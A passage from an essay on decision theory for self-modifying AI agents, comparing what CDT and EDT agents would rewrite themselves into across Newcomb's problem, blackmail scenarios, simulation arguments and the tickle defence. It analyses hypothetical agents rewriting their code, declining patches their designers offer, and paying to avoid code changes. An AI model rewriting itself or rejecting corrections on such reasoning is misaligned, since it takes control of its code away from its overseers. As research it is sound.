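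The agent makes the same choice even if the predictor knew at 6:59 that it was about to get a chance to rewrite itself. She can simulate the old code to see which program it writes and what that program does. The agent may know that she has done this and conclude that box B is almost certainly empty. But with *p* at 1%, it values the one-boxer at $10,000 and the two-boxer at $11,000, so it still builds the two-boxer. An agent whose old code was going to write a one-boxer would usually have found the million in the box.

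Whether the rewrite can affect the predictor's forecast depends on where she gets her information, not on when she makes the forecast. If she copies the code at 6:59 but fills the box at 7:30, the rewrite still has no effect. It does affect the forecast if launching a successor makes her look again and refill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention an extreme case, a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. Such an agent could never influence her forecast by committing itself to taking one box, so CDT never recommends the commitment.

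An agent that expects to meet both sorts of predictor would want a program that takes one box if the predictor's information dates from after 7:00 and otherwise takes both. By the agent's reckoning, taking both boxes in the second case earns it an extra $1,000 each time. If the agent could install only a program that always did the same thing, it would choose one that takes one box, unless more than 979 in every 980 of its predictors had read the old code.

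### Rewriting before and after a copy

Soares and Fallenstein show that a single agent can come down on both sides of this line in the course of one story. They use the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, in which mutual cooperation pays the agent 2 and mutual defection pays it 1. Events run as follows:

1. At *t* = 1, the agent may rewrite its code.
2. At *t* = 2, someone copies the agent.
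3. At *t* = 3, each of the two machines may rewrite its own code.
4. At *t* = 4, they play.

If the agent does nothing at *t* = 1, there will be two CDT agents at *t* = 4. Both will defect, and it will get 1. If it installs a program that cooperates, the copying will duplicate that program, both machines will cooperate, and it will get 2. The copy's move is an effect of the rewrite, so a CDT agent takes it into account and rewrites itself. (This assumes that neither machine can tell whether it is the original. If the program could tell, the agent would prefer one that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy, for a payoff of 3.)

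Now suppose the agent did not rewrite itself at *t* = 1. At *t* = 3 neither machine's rewrite can affect the other, so each reasons, as a CDT agent always does in this game, that it would get one point less by cooperating, whatever the other does. The agent therefore refuses the program it would have installed at *t* = 1. The other machine is identical, so it refuses too, and each gets 1.

If either machine had a switch that installed the cooperative program in both at once, it would throw the switch, because doing so would cause a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But it will not rewrite itself alone to cooperate, even though the other machine is certain to do the same. Soares and Fallenstein agree that an outside programmer who can alter just one machine after the copying should make it defect, and at *t* = 3 each machine reasons as though it were that programmer.

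### A target that drifts

At both *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, the agent has the same utilities and tries to get the highest expected payoff. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that "maximise expected utility" doesn't determine which act is best without a method for working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. They call the combination of preferences and counterfactuals an *optimization target*.

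When a CDT agent evaluates an act, it holds fixed everything the act does not cause, which includes more of the world as time passes. At *t* = 1 the agent's actions can still affect the copy's code, but at *t* = 3 that code is part of the past. So the quantity the agent maximizes changes even though its preferences don't. At *t* = 1 the agent can foresee this change, and preventing it gains one point. Once the change has happened, the agent would give up to one point to keep the cooperative program from running on its own machine.

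This resembles the robot that wants paperclips today and will want staples tomorrow. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay on choices that correlate with events they don't cause, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of a CDT agent as one that cares only about its causal future, and so loses parts of its values as time passes. Rewriting itself prevents further loss but doesn't restore what it has already lost. This view predicts the agent's behaviour well, but it seems a little off as a description of the agent's values. A CDT agent facing a box that someone filled at 6:59 would still very much like the box to be full, even though it doesn't count the contents as something it can affect.

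### Son-of-CDT

The successor that would stop the drift is Son-of-CDT. At rewriting time *t*, the CDT agent considers every policy its successor could follow, works out what installing each one would cause, and installs the best. From then on the successor acts as the agent at time *t* would have wanted, even in situations where a fresh CDT calculation would recommend something else. For Newcomb's problem and a rewrite at 7:00, the resulting program is short:

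```python
REWRITING_TIME = 7.00

def son_of_cdt(code_read_at):
    if code_read_at > REWRITING_TIME:
        return "one box"
    return "both boxes"
```

The clock time is a proxy for whether the rewrite causally influenced the predictor's knowledge of the agent. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, places this agent midway between CDT and updateless decision theory. The agent acts as if it controls everything that is both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its own creation. Arbital says the time of the rewrite has "magical significance" for the agent.

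All of its descendants treat the same moment as special. Suppose Son-of-CDT, created at 7:00, is about to build a successor of its own at 9:00. It expects that successor to play Newcomb's problem twice, once with a predictor who read the family's code at 6:30 and once with a predictor who read it at 8:00. Each is right 99% of the time. Son-of-CDT can give its successor a cut-off of 6:00, 7:00 or 9:00, and it judges the options by what installing them at 7:00 would have caused. The probability *p* that the first box is full is therefore fixed, and adds the same $1,000,000*p* to every row, which the table leaves out:

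| Successor's cut-off | Predictor who read at 6:30 | Predictor who read at 8:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6:00** | One box: $0 | One box: $990,000 | $990,000 |
| **7:00** | Both boxes: $1,000 | One box: $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **9:00** | Both boxes: $1,000 | Both boxes: $11,000 | $12,000 |

Son-of-CDT would lose money by its own standard if it moved the cut-off in either direction, so it gives its successor the same cut-off. An ordinary CDT agent rewriting itself at 9:00 would have chosen 9:00 as the cut-off, because both readings would already have happened.

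Delay is therefore expensive for the original CDT agent. If there is a 1% chance that a predictor will read its code within the next hour, putting off the rewrite by an hour costs the agent an expected $9,790 (1% of $979,000).

Beyond this, it's hard to say what Son-of-CDT looks like in detail. The name refers to whatever program does best by the CDT agent's calculation, and that depends on the world. In a city that charges robots for running C++, the best program will be in some other language. An LDT agent would one-box against every predictor and end up richer, but the CDT agent doesn't simply build one because it calculates that an LDT successor would give up $1,000 whenever the predictor had read the old code. If it expected to meet only one such predictor, though, and programming an exception for that case cost $5,000, it would leave the exception out.

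### Two kinds of blackmail

A thousand dollars makes the cut-off look like a harmless quirk. Soares and Fallenstein raise the stakes with two stories about blackmail.

In the first, *Counterfactual Blackmail*, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for perfectly predicting any program whose source code the researcher has read, acquires the agent's code and writes a computer virus that would crash the market. If the virus goes off, the researcher and the agent will each lose at least $150 million. After releasing it, the researcher would send the agent proof and demand $100 million. The virus would stay dormant for a day, giving the agent time to stop it by paying. But the researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only after becoming quite sure that the agent will pay.

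Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the agent's code, and so releases the virus. An agent that was going to refuse would never have received the demand and would have lost nothing.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself *before* the researcher obtains its code can easily avoid the blackmail. Installing a program that refuses to pay would cause the researcher to give up after reading it. If the agent is certain that it would otherwise be blackmailed, the rewrite is worth $100 million to it.

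The second story, *Retro Blackmail*, changes the order of events. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code when the agent gets an opportunity to rewrite itself. The researcher then decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about the opportunity and has to work out from the original code how the agent will use it.

Suppose somebody offers the agent a free patch that would make it refuse all such demands. The agent reasons that the researcher's decision depends on what the original code does in the researcher's forecast. Call whatever goes through the agent's reasoning there the *instance*. The agent's own decision about the patch has no causal effect on the instance. Let *r* be the probability that the instance turns the patch down, in which case the researcher will expect payment and release the virus. The agent's expected losses are:

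```
Accept the patch:   r × $150 million
Decline the patch:  r × $100 million
```

Accepting is worse by *r* × $50 million, so the agent declines. The instance runs the same code, so it declines too. The virus arrives and the agent pays $100 million. An EDT agent and an LDT agent would both accept the patch and lose nothing. The EDT agent would treat its own acceptance as evidence about the instance, and the LDT agent would choose as if it were choosing for both.

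The CDT agent will even pay to be left unpatched. If *r* is 1, a fee of $49 million plus a ransom of $100 million costs it $149 million, less than the $150 million it expects to lose with the patch. It would be indifferent at a fee of $50 million. If *r* is one half, it would pay a fee of at most $25 million.

Soares and Fallenstein remark in a footnote that the amount depends on *r*, and that *r* can consistently be 1 on some causal graphs. One such graph has the original code as a common cause of the instance's decision and the agent's. An agent that knows this code, and knows that the code makes it decline patches, can infer that the instance declines too, and the belief then confirms itself. On a graph where the instance's decision is just an uncertain event somewhere else, the agent has no basis for such confidence and will pay less.

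Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent. The researcher works from the agent's original code, so even on its first day of operation the agent would think it can't affect the instance's decision. Having the agent choose whole policies instead of acts isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the best policy before taking account of what it has observed. This version refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because its counterfactuals leave out the link between the agent and the instance.

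### How much do the old predictions matter?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can't rely on an agent built to follow CDT to find a better theory itself. A capable agent has good reason to improve its own methods, but they expect it to get better at hitting its current target, not to replace that target with a better one by default.

In the discussion under Carlsmith's essay, a commenter, Dweomite, offers a sympathetic version of the hope. Two friends, Alice and Bob, have complete faith in CDT. They hear about Newcomb's problem and agree that one should take both boxes if the problem comes as a surprise, but should commit to taking one box if given the opportunity. Alice then points out that they have that opportunity now. They set out to commit themselves for the whole class of such problems, do a good deal of mathematics, and end up with something much like a logical decision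 theory without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replies that a CDT agent was "born with too dumb of a prior for even self-modification to save it". dxu argues that Alice and Bob end up with Son-of-CDT, which would still take both boxes if Omega, the predictor, made its prediction before they talked, even if Omega foresaw how the talk would end.

Defenders of CDT can say this hardly ever matters. When engineers first switch on an agent, there may be nobody who has read its code and is waiting to act on a prediction of its behavior. In that case, installing a given program has the same consequences whether one traces them causally or logically, and Son-of-CDT loses nothing. After it takes over, only links formed before then can hurt it, and these should matter less over time.

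This is a reasonable point about accidental encounters. If the chance of ever facing Retro Blackmail is one in a million, the expected loss is $100. But anyone who keeps a copy of the original code can also create such a case deliberately, and has a motive to do so if the agent is known to pay. The people who had an agent's code first include some of those best placed to predict it. Soares and Fallenstein's example of an imperfect predictor is a team of programmers who know the agent's inner workings and can foresee with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

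Some links may also be in place before any agent has a chance to modify itself. If the universe is large enough to contain distant agents that reason in the same way, a CDT agent is in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma with them from its first moment, so neither it nor any of its descendants will ever cooperate with them. How much this matters depends on assumptions about cosmology and on how much the agent values distant events, and I would not rest the case on it.

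A defender might instead object that old predictions are unfair because they reward or penalise a program for what its ancestor would have done. They are unfair to the successor, since two successors with identical policies can face different boxes if different agents built them. This may excuse Son-of-CDT, but it doesn't excuse the CDT agent that built it, because what that agent would write is part of its own policy, and its payoff depends only on that policy.

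### "I might be the simulation"

A more ambitious defence is that a CDT agent never had to lose in these cases. The predictor presumably makes her forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulation is accurate enough, the simulated agent can't tell that it is simulated. So an agent facing the two boxes should wonder whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

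Cooper and colleagues work through the numbers. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half, the advantage of taking one box is

```
0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500
```

Much less doubt would be enough, since taking one box is better once the agent's probability of being simulated exceeds 1 in 1,001. The predictor need not be very accurate either. Cooper and colleagues describe one who tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs the simulation on tails. She is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how probable it is that an agent in a case like this is the simulation, and the two leading answers are a quarter and a third. On either answer a CDT agent takes one box, because its expected payoff is higher by $249,250 if the probability is a quarter and by about $332,667 if it is a third.

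The same reasoning carries over to rewriting. An agent at 7:00 that might be a simulation of itself at 7:00 has a causal reason to write a one-boxer even if the predictor read its code at 6:59. It can also be tried on Retro Blackmail. Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the instance in the researcher's forecast, and suppose it expects its counterpart to turn the patch down. If it is the instance, accepting the patch prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, the virus is coming anyway, and accepting turns a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. In millions of dollars, accepting is worth

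```
100s − 50(1 − s) = 150s − 50
```

which is positive when *s* is above one third. At one half, the patch is worth $25 million to an agent that would otherwise have paid $49 million to avoid it. Below one third, the outcome depends on what the agent expects of itself. If it expects its counterpart to decline, it declines. If it expects its counterpart to accept, then accepting costs the real agent nothing and the instance's acceptance saves $150 million, so it accepts. Both expectations confirm themselves.

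So the reply can work only if several things are true. First, the simulated agent has to care what happens to the real one. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an essay that defends one-boxing along these lines, relies on this assumption and acknowledges that it might fail. Suppose an agent wants money only for itself and expects that, if it is simulated, the predictor will switch it off in a minute. Taking one box would gain it nothing if it is simulated and cost it $1,000 if it is real, so an agent unsure which it is will take both. Designers could build an agent to care about its real counterpart, but CDT doesn't require it to.

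For the same reason, doubt about its identity doesn't help the CDT agent at *t* = 3 in the copying story. It may have no idea whether it is the original or the copy, but defecting earns it one point more either way. Carlsmith regards cases like this as decisive, and denies that uncertainty about one's identity can save CDT.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might get around this by identifying with anything that is certain to act as it does, whether or not anybody is running a simulation. Such an agent gives probability one half to being "itself" and one half to being the part of the world that settles the copy's move. Cooperating lowers its score by 1 in the first position and raises it by 2 in the second, so cooperating raises its expected score by half a point. But the machine in the second position is supposed to care about the score of the machine in the first, and not about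 its own. The agent gets the right answer by taking a rather strange view of where it might be, and somebody who didn't already want it to cooperate would have little reason to accept that view.

The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. In practice, agents often could. A trading program might recognise live prices that the researcher couldn't have known when making the forecast. Even an irrelevant detail is enough, and Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins who wear different-coloured shoes. If the simulated agent wears red shoes and the agent sees that its own are blue, it loses its causal reason for taking one box. The forecast is still just as accurate, provided shoe colour doesn't influence the agent's choice.

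Some predictors don't simulate anything, such as the one who reads DNA or one who proves a theorem about the agent's code. The agent can't plausibly be inside these predictors' forecasts unless it accepts the wider notion of identity.

Even with that wider notion, CDT doesn't guarantee that an agent will end up with the best policy. Cooper and colleagues consider cases where the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act. They prove that a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can always settle on the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance, in the sense that once it expects to follow the policy, it sees no gain in departing from it. But it may also settle on a worse one. In their main example, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who must choose twice with no memory of the first time, and who counts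 as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model her twin as running three simulations of her on each occasion and following the majority five times in six. The best she can do is cooperate with a probability of about 88%, which is worth about 2.19 to her. She can settle on that policy, but she can also settle on always defecting, worth about 2.08, or on cooperating with a probability of about 36%, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst possible policy.

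They prove that when the predictor's behaviour jumps instead of varying smoothly, no reasonable set of beliefs about one's location will always make the best policy available. The blackmailer's behaviour may well jump. If the researcher releases the virus whenever the chance of payment is above 95%, say, and never when it is below, the encouraging theorem doesn't cover an agent that can randomise. The calculation with *s* still holds for an agent that simply accepts or declines.

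The dispute therefore depends on which causal graph represents the agent's situation. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* draws Newcomb's problem with the agent's mind at 7:00 as a common ancestor of the prediction and the 8:00 choice. A CDT agent intervenes on the choice, which leaves the prediction unchanged. In the simulation argument, the graph contains two choices, one real and one simulated, and the agent is unsure which it is making. The definition of CDT doesn't determine which graph is right. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent spread over several machines may be hard to place in any such graph, because the boundary between the agent and its environment is unclear.

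A CDT agent that accepts the simulation argument will also build a different successor. It has no reason to include a 7:00 cut-off for predictors who may be simulating it at that moment, but it will keep the cut-off for predictors who read its genes.

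## What would an evidential decision theorist turn itself into?

An EDT agent already takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor read its code long ago, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself for that problem. But Soares and Fallenstein say that, compared with CDT, EDT suffers from "similar instability under self-modification, for similar reasons." They give no derivation, but an example elsewhere in their paper contains the numbers needed for one. The resulting successor differs from Son-of-CDT because it treats cases differently according to what the agent knew when it wrote the code, whether or not the code could have caused anything.

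### Evidential Blackmail

In the example, an artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive may have to resign over a scandal. The agent puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and expects to lose $150 million if there is one. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million if one of these is true:

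- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse.

The message explains the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which of the two is true.

An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because the scandal has either happened or not and paying can't change that.

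Now go back to before the researcher has read any code, and let the agent choose its program. No program makes a scandal more or less likely, so the 0.4% stays where it is. In millions of dollars, the agent's losses are:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code that pays** | Message arrives, loses 100 | No message, loses 150 | 100.2 |
| **Code that refuses** | No message, loses 0 | Message arrives, loses 150 | 0.6 |

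Before the message arrives, the EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million for the code that refuses. Once the message has arrived, it would pay up to $50 million to avoid that code, because it now treats having the code as evidence of a scandal. Its preferences haven't changed, and it has found no mistake in its earlier reasoning. It has only learned that the message came. EDT is not reflectively consistent, because an EDT agent wouldn't approve a successor that also uses EDT before the message arrives.

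The trap works only if the researcher predicts the agent almost perfectly. If the researcher is right only 99% of the time, a refusing agent that gets the message should put the chance of a scandal at about 28%, because most such messages come from the researcher's mistakes. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $43 million, less than paying would, so the EDT agent refuses. Because a scandal is so unlikely to begin with, the researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time before the agent pays.

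Fallenstein (2014) described the same scheme earlier in *Exploiting EDT*. In a comment there, Abram Demski points out that an EDT agent that knew about the scheme in advance would send the researcher's emails to its spam folder and block the researcher's calls. Fallenstein replies that this looks like an effect of EDT's instability under self-modification, except that the agent handicaps itself by external means. A CDT agent would likewise pay for a potion that left it unable to lift more than one box, if it could drink the potion before the predictor looked.

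An agent that never reads the message never pays, so the spam filter is also worth $99.6 million. But the filter blocks a reliable warning of a scandal, which an agent running the refusing code would receive. If the warning let the agent sell some shares and cut its loss to $120 million, the refusing code would be worth $120,000 more than the filter.

### Retro Blackmail, before and after the news

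In Retro Blackmail, the researcher releases the virus after forecasting, from the agent's original code, that it will turn down the patch that would make it refuse to pay. The CDT agent does turn it down, but the EDT agent takes its own acceptance as evidence that the researcher foresaw it. If the forecast is right with probability *q* whichever way the agent chooses, its expected losses are:

```
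Accept the patch:   (1 − q) × $150 million
Decline the patch:  q × $100 million
```

Accepting the patch is better whenever *q* is above 60%. When *q* is 99%, the expected cost is $1.5 million with the patch and $99 million without it, so the EDT agent would pay up to $97.5 million for a patch that the CDT agent would pay to avoid.

This lasts until the agent learns that the virus is out. From then on, accepting the patch means losing $150 million and declining it means losing $100 million, so the agent declines. The accuracy of the forecast no longer matters, because the agent already knows what the forecast was.

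Less conclusive news can also change the agent's decision. Suppose *q* is 99% and the agent notices an odd movement in the market that is *L* times as likely if the virus is out as if it isn't. The probability that the virus is out is then *L*/(*L* + 99) if the agent accepts the patch and 99*L*/(99*L* + 1) if it declines. When *L* is 100, the expected cost is about $75 million for accepting and $100 million for declining, so the agent still accepts. When *L* is 1,000, the expected cost of accepting rises to about $136 million and the agent declines. It switches when *L* is about 198. What the agent can cause is the same in both cases, and a CDT agent would decline in both.

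### A cut-off set by knowledge

At rewriting time, then, an EDT agent installs the program that looks best given everything it knows at that moment, and the program sticks to this policy whatever it learns later. By analogy with Son-of-CDT, we can call it Son-of-EDT. For Newcomb's problem and a rewrite at 7:00, it looks like this:

```python
REWRITING_TIME = 7.00

def son_of_edt(saw_box_b_at):    # infinity if it never looked
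    if saw_box_b_at < REWRITING_TIME:
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

For Son-of-CDT, what matters is when the predictor got her information about the agent. For Son-of-EDT, it is when the agent got its information about the box. They disagree when the predictor has read the old code and the agent hasn't looked:

| Situation at 7:00 | Son-of-CDT | Son-of-EDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor will read the new code** | One box | One box |
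| **Predictor read the old code, agent hasn't seen inside box B** | Both boxes | One box |
| **Predictor read the old code, agent has seen inside box B** | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If Son-of-EDT looks into the box at 7:30 and sees the million, it still leaves the extra $1,000 behind, whereas an ordinary EDT agent would take it. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* discusses a version in which the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The writer's friends suggested that EDT would notice how badly it does there and choose to precommit. By the reasoning above, it would do so only if it got the chance before it saw the boxes.

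Everitt and colleagues work through two related variants. In one, the agent may look into box B before choosing. The EDT agent avoids looking because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. The CDT agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes anyway. In the other variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The EDT agent declines the contract because it expects $990,000 without it and $700,000 with it. The CDT agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made her forecast. In their model, it initially thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty, so it expects $501,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it.

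### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

These variants involve more than one choice, and Everitt and colleagues had to extend both theories to cover them. Let *h* be the agent's history, *a* its next act, *e* what it observes next and π the policy it plans to follow. The value of an act is

```
V(h, a) = Σ P(e | ...) · ( u(e) + V(history so far, next act under π) )
```

where the sum runs over the possible observations. The theories fill in the probability differently:

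```
action-evidential:  P(e | h, a)
policy-evidential:  P(e | h, a, and all later acts follow π)
causal:             P(e | h, do(a))
```

In each case the agent may adopt only a *time-consistent* policy, one whose later acts will still look best to the agent when it has to take them.

The two evidential versions disagree about whether to pay the doctor in the parasite case. In the example Everitt and colleagues give, the parasite infects half of all agents, and the illness costs 10 units of utility. The doctor's fee is 4, and petting a kitten gains 1. An agent that doesn't see the doctor is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy and has a 20% chance if it is infected. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. An agent that conditions only on its next act values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, slightly worse than paying the fee, so it pays. An agent that conditions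 on its whole plan, to skip the doctor and leave any kitten alone, lowers its probability of having the parasite from 50% to about 35%. It values that plan at about −3.5, slightly better than paying the fee, so it doesn't pay.

The two agents also disagree about how bad it would be to look into box B, though both leave it shut. The action-evidential agent doesn't count looking as evidence of anything, so it values looking and then taking both boxes at $501,000. The policy-evidential agent values the same plan at $11,000, because the predictor has probably left box B empty if the agent plans to take both boxes. The action-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. The larger figure seems right for an agent that knows what it would do after looking, since the predictor knows that too.

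When the options are programs, the two versions differ little, because installing a program is a single act that settles every later act. An action-evidential agent that conditions on installing "look, then take one box whatever is there" has in effect conditioned on a whole policy. If the predictor foresees the installation, the program is worth $990,000, and the agent can look into the box without lowering its expected payoff.

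EDT also has an advantage over CDT here, because its choices don't depend on whether uncertainty is modelled as hidden facts or as chance. Everitt and colleagues show that the causal and action-evidential agents agree whenever no fact about the world is hidden from them. They then convert a model with hidden facts into one with none by treating the same uncertainty as chance in how the environment responds. The evidential agents behave as before, because the probabilities of acts and observations are the same. The causal agent starts to act like the action-evidential agent, which can be a complete change from its earlier behaviour. So what a CDT agent would turn itself into depends on which uncertainties its designers model as hidden facts, and there is no general rule for deciding this.

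Another version of EDT suits agents whose code may change without their consent. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes an agent that plans only one step ahead. It picks the act with the highest expected future reward and predicts its own later acts as it would predict anything else. One motivating example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation may flip bits in its memory. A robot that always assumes it will carry out its plans keeps going back into the dangerous room, because each time it plans to behave properly.

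The drawback is that an agent may not trust itself enough. Wyeth imagines an agent on an island that would like to swim to another one. It swims very well, but it isn't certain that it won't choose to sink once in the water. If arriving is worth 10 and drowning −1,000, and the agent sees even a 2% chance that it will sink, jumping in has an expected value of −10.2, so it stays where it is. If it could first install a program that was certain to swim, the rewrite would be worth 10. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken.

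### Would it rewrite itself just to get good news?

David Lewis charged that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory, answered this sort of complaint by saying that there is no real difference between preferring something as a news item and preferring it as an act, "for you make the news" (quoted in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) side with Lewis but think Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, because functional decision theory gives the same answer there as EDT, and its flaws, whatever they are, don't come from hiding from bad news.

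Evidential Blackmail is a better test, and in it an EDT agent will rewrite itself just to get good news. Suppose engineers have given the agent code that refuses to pay, the message arrives, and the agent has one chance to change its code before replying. It calculates that switching to code that pays reduces its loss from $150 million to $100 million, so it will switch, and will pay up to $50 million for the chance to switch. In return, it gets only the belief that there was no scandal.

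In other cases the answer depends on whether the *writing* of the code is correlated with the hidden fact. Consider the single-choice version of the parasite case, in which the agent already has a kitten in its hands and no doctor is available. The utilities are the same, and half of all agents are infected. But let the agent choose its code the day before:

| | Code that pets | Code that refrains |
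|---|---|---|
| **Parasite has no influence on code-writing** | −4 | −5 |
| **80% of infected and 20% of healthy agents write code that pets** | −7 | −2 |

In the first row, writing the code gives the agent no evidence about its health, so it installs code that pets the kitten. This gains the agent 1 unit of utility and makes its successor behave as a CDT agent would. EDT again recommends its own replacement, and here the recommendation is sensible. In the second row, the agent would give up 5 units of utility for code that refrains from petting the kitten, although that code's only effect is to make it miss out on the kitten.

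The agent can also go wrong in a subtler way. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something out of character if it rains. They answer that it couldn't, because the agent would usually drop the plan once it was raining, which makes the plan time-inconsistent. But an agent that can rewrite itself can bind itself to the plan, so time inconsistency no longer protects it from this mistake.

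To see the size of the error, suppose the chance of rain is 50%. The agent thinks it has a 1% chance of standing on its head if it rains and a 99% chance of going for its usual walk if it doesn't. Conditioning on the policy "headstand if wet, walk if dry" keeps only the futures in which the agent does these things. That leaves 0.5% of the original probability for rain and 49.5% for dry weather, so the agent concludes that the chance of rain is 1%. It should instead condition on *installing* the program. A machine with that program is certain to follow the policy whether or not it rains, so the chance of rain stays at 50%.

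An EDT agent can also reject a useful rewrite because making it would be bad news. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had hit it. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent concludes that it is damaged and would pay to have itself reset. Similarly, suppose a patch would gain an agent $10, but installing it would be so out of character that, conditional on doing so, the agent thinks it is 90% likely to have a fault that costs $50 to repair. The agent then values installing the patch at −$35 and leaves its code alone.

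### Does self-knowledge solve the problem?

The standard reply on behalf of EDT is the *tickle defence*. If the parasite makes agents pet kittens by giving them an urge to do so, an agent can notice the urge (the "tickle") before it acts. Petting the kitten then gives the agent no further evidence about its own health.

The numbers from the parasite case show how this works. Suppose that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones have the urge, that agents nearly always act on it, and that the parasite influences petting in no other way. To an agent that conditions on its act, the two options are worth approximately:

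| | Pet | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't know whether it has the urge** | −7 | −2 |
| **Knows it has the urge** | −7 | −8 |
| **Knows it doesn't have the urge** | −1 | −2 |

An agent that knows its own urges pets the kitten in either case, just as a CDT agent does. In statistical terms, the urge *screens off* the act from the parasite. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) traces the general argument to Jeffrey and to Ellery Eells, who held that the agent's ability to anticipate its own choices screens off the act. This defence might suit an AI especially well. Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with using the smoking version of the parasite case against EDT, because an AI would know its own utility function and could take it into account. *Is EDT correct* similarly rejects a more exotic case, in which a law of physics affects both the number of planets and the agent's taste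 for gum, because the correlation should vanish once the agent conditions on what it already knows about its own thinking.

However, *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* points out that the same defence also leads Eells's EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied only on the agent's beliefs and desires, and the agent knows what these are, taking one box provides no further evidence that box B is full.

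This would also change what the agent turns itself into. Suppose the researcher in the scandal case bases the forecast on what the agent is inclined to do when it reads the message, and the agent can observe that inclination in itself. If it is inclined to pay, the message means there is no scandal, and refusing saves it $100 million. If it is inclined to refuse, the message means there is a scandal, and paying would only raise its loss from $150 million to $250 million. It refuses either way, so it doesn't need special code. But in Retro Blackmail, the same self-knowledge makes the researcher's forecast look settled, so the agent declines the patch for the same reason the CDT agent does. Its successor would have much the same cut-off as Son-of-CDT, because what the agent knew when it rewrote itself includes what it knew about itself.

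Whether the defence works depends on what the predictor tracks. The agent can observe an urge before it decides, but the researcher in Evidential Blackmail foresees the decision itself, including any last-minute change of heart. Knowing its own beliefs and desires doesn't help the agent unless it also knows how its deliberation will end, which it doesn't yet know because it is still deliberating. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes that the tickle defence can't save EDT when the correlation between a bad decision and a good outcome is perfect. It reaches the same conclusion about a related defence, under which an agent should choose only what it would still endorse after learning that it had chosen it. Soares and Fallenstein also give Evidential Blackmail as a case where Eells's defence fails.

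In the comments on Fallenstein's essay, Demski tries to apply the defence anyway. The agent recognises that it is the type that pays, so even when it imagines refusing, it expects that the researcher predicted payment and there is no scandal. It therefore refuses, which contradicts the assumption that it is the type that pays. Demski finds this implausible, because an agent that imagines refusing would probably also imagine that the argument had failed and that the researcher had foreseen the refusal.

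He then tries a more exact model, in which the agent follows a "chicken rule": if it can prove that it will take an action, it takes a different one. The rule keeps the agent uncertain about its own acts, as an EDT agent needs to be, but it also stops the agent from knowing that it is the type that pays. The agent still knows that the researcher's prediction is correct, so it pays.

The defence will therefore most likely succeed only in part. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a suitable account of deliberation can make the two theories agree in some cases but not all. An EDT agent that knows itself well could pet the kitten without new code, and still take one box when the predictor foresees its actual choice. But it would still pay the researcher $100 million once the message had arrived, so it would have the same reason as before to install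 code that refuses.

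## How does a logical decision theory choose code?

An agent that follows a logical decision theory (LDT) installs the patch in Retro Blackmail, as an EDT agent does, and refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail, as a CDT agent does. This combination comes from two ideas, either of which a theory can adopt without the other. First, the agent chooses what its decision algorithm returns wherever anyone runs or predicts it, instead of choosing one physical act. Second, it chooses a whole policy using the beliefs it held before its observations, instead of choosing the best act given what it has since learned.

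### One output for every instance

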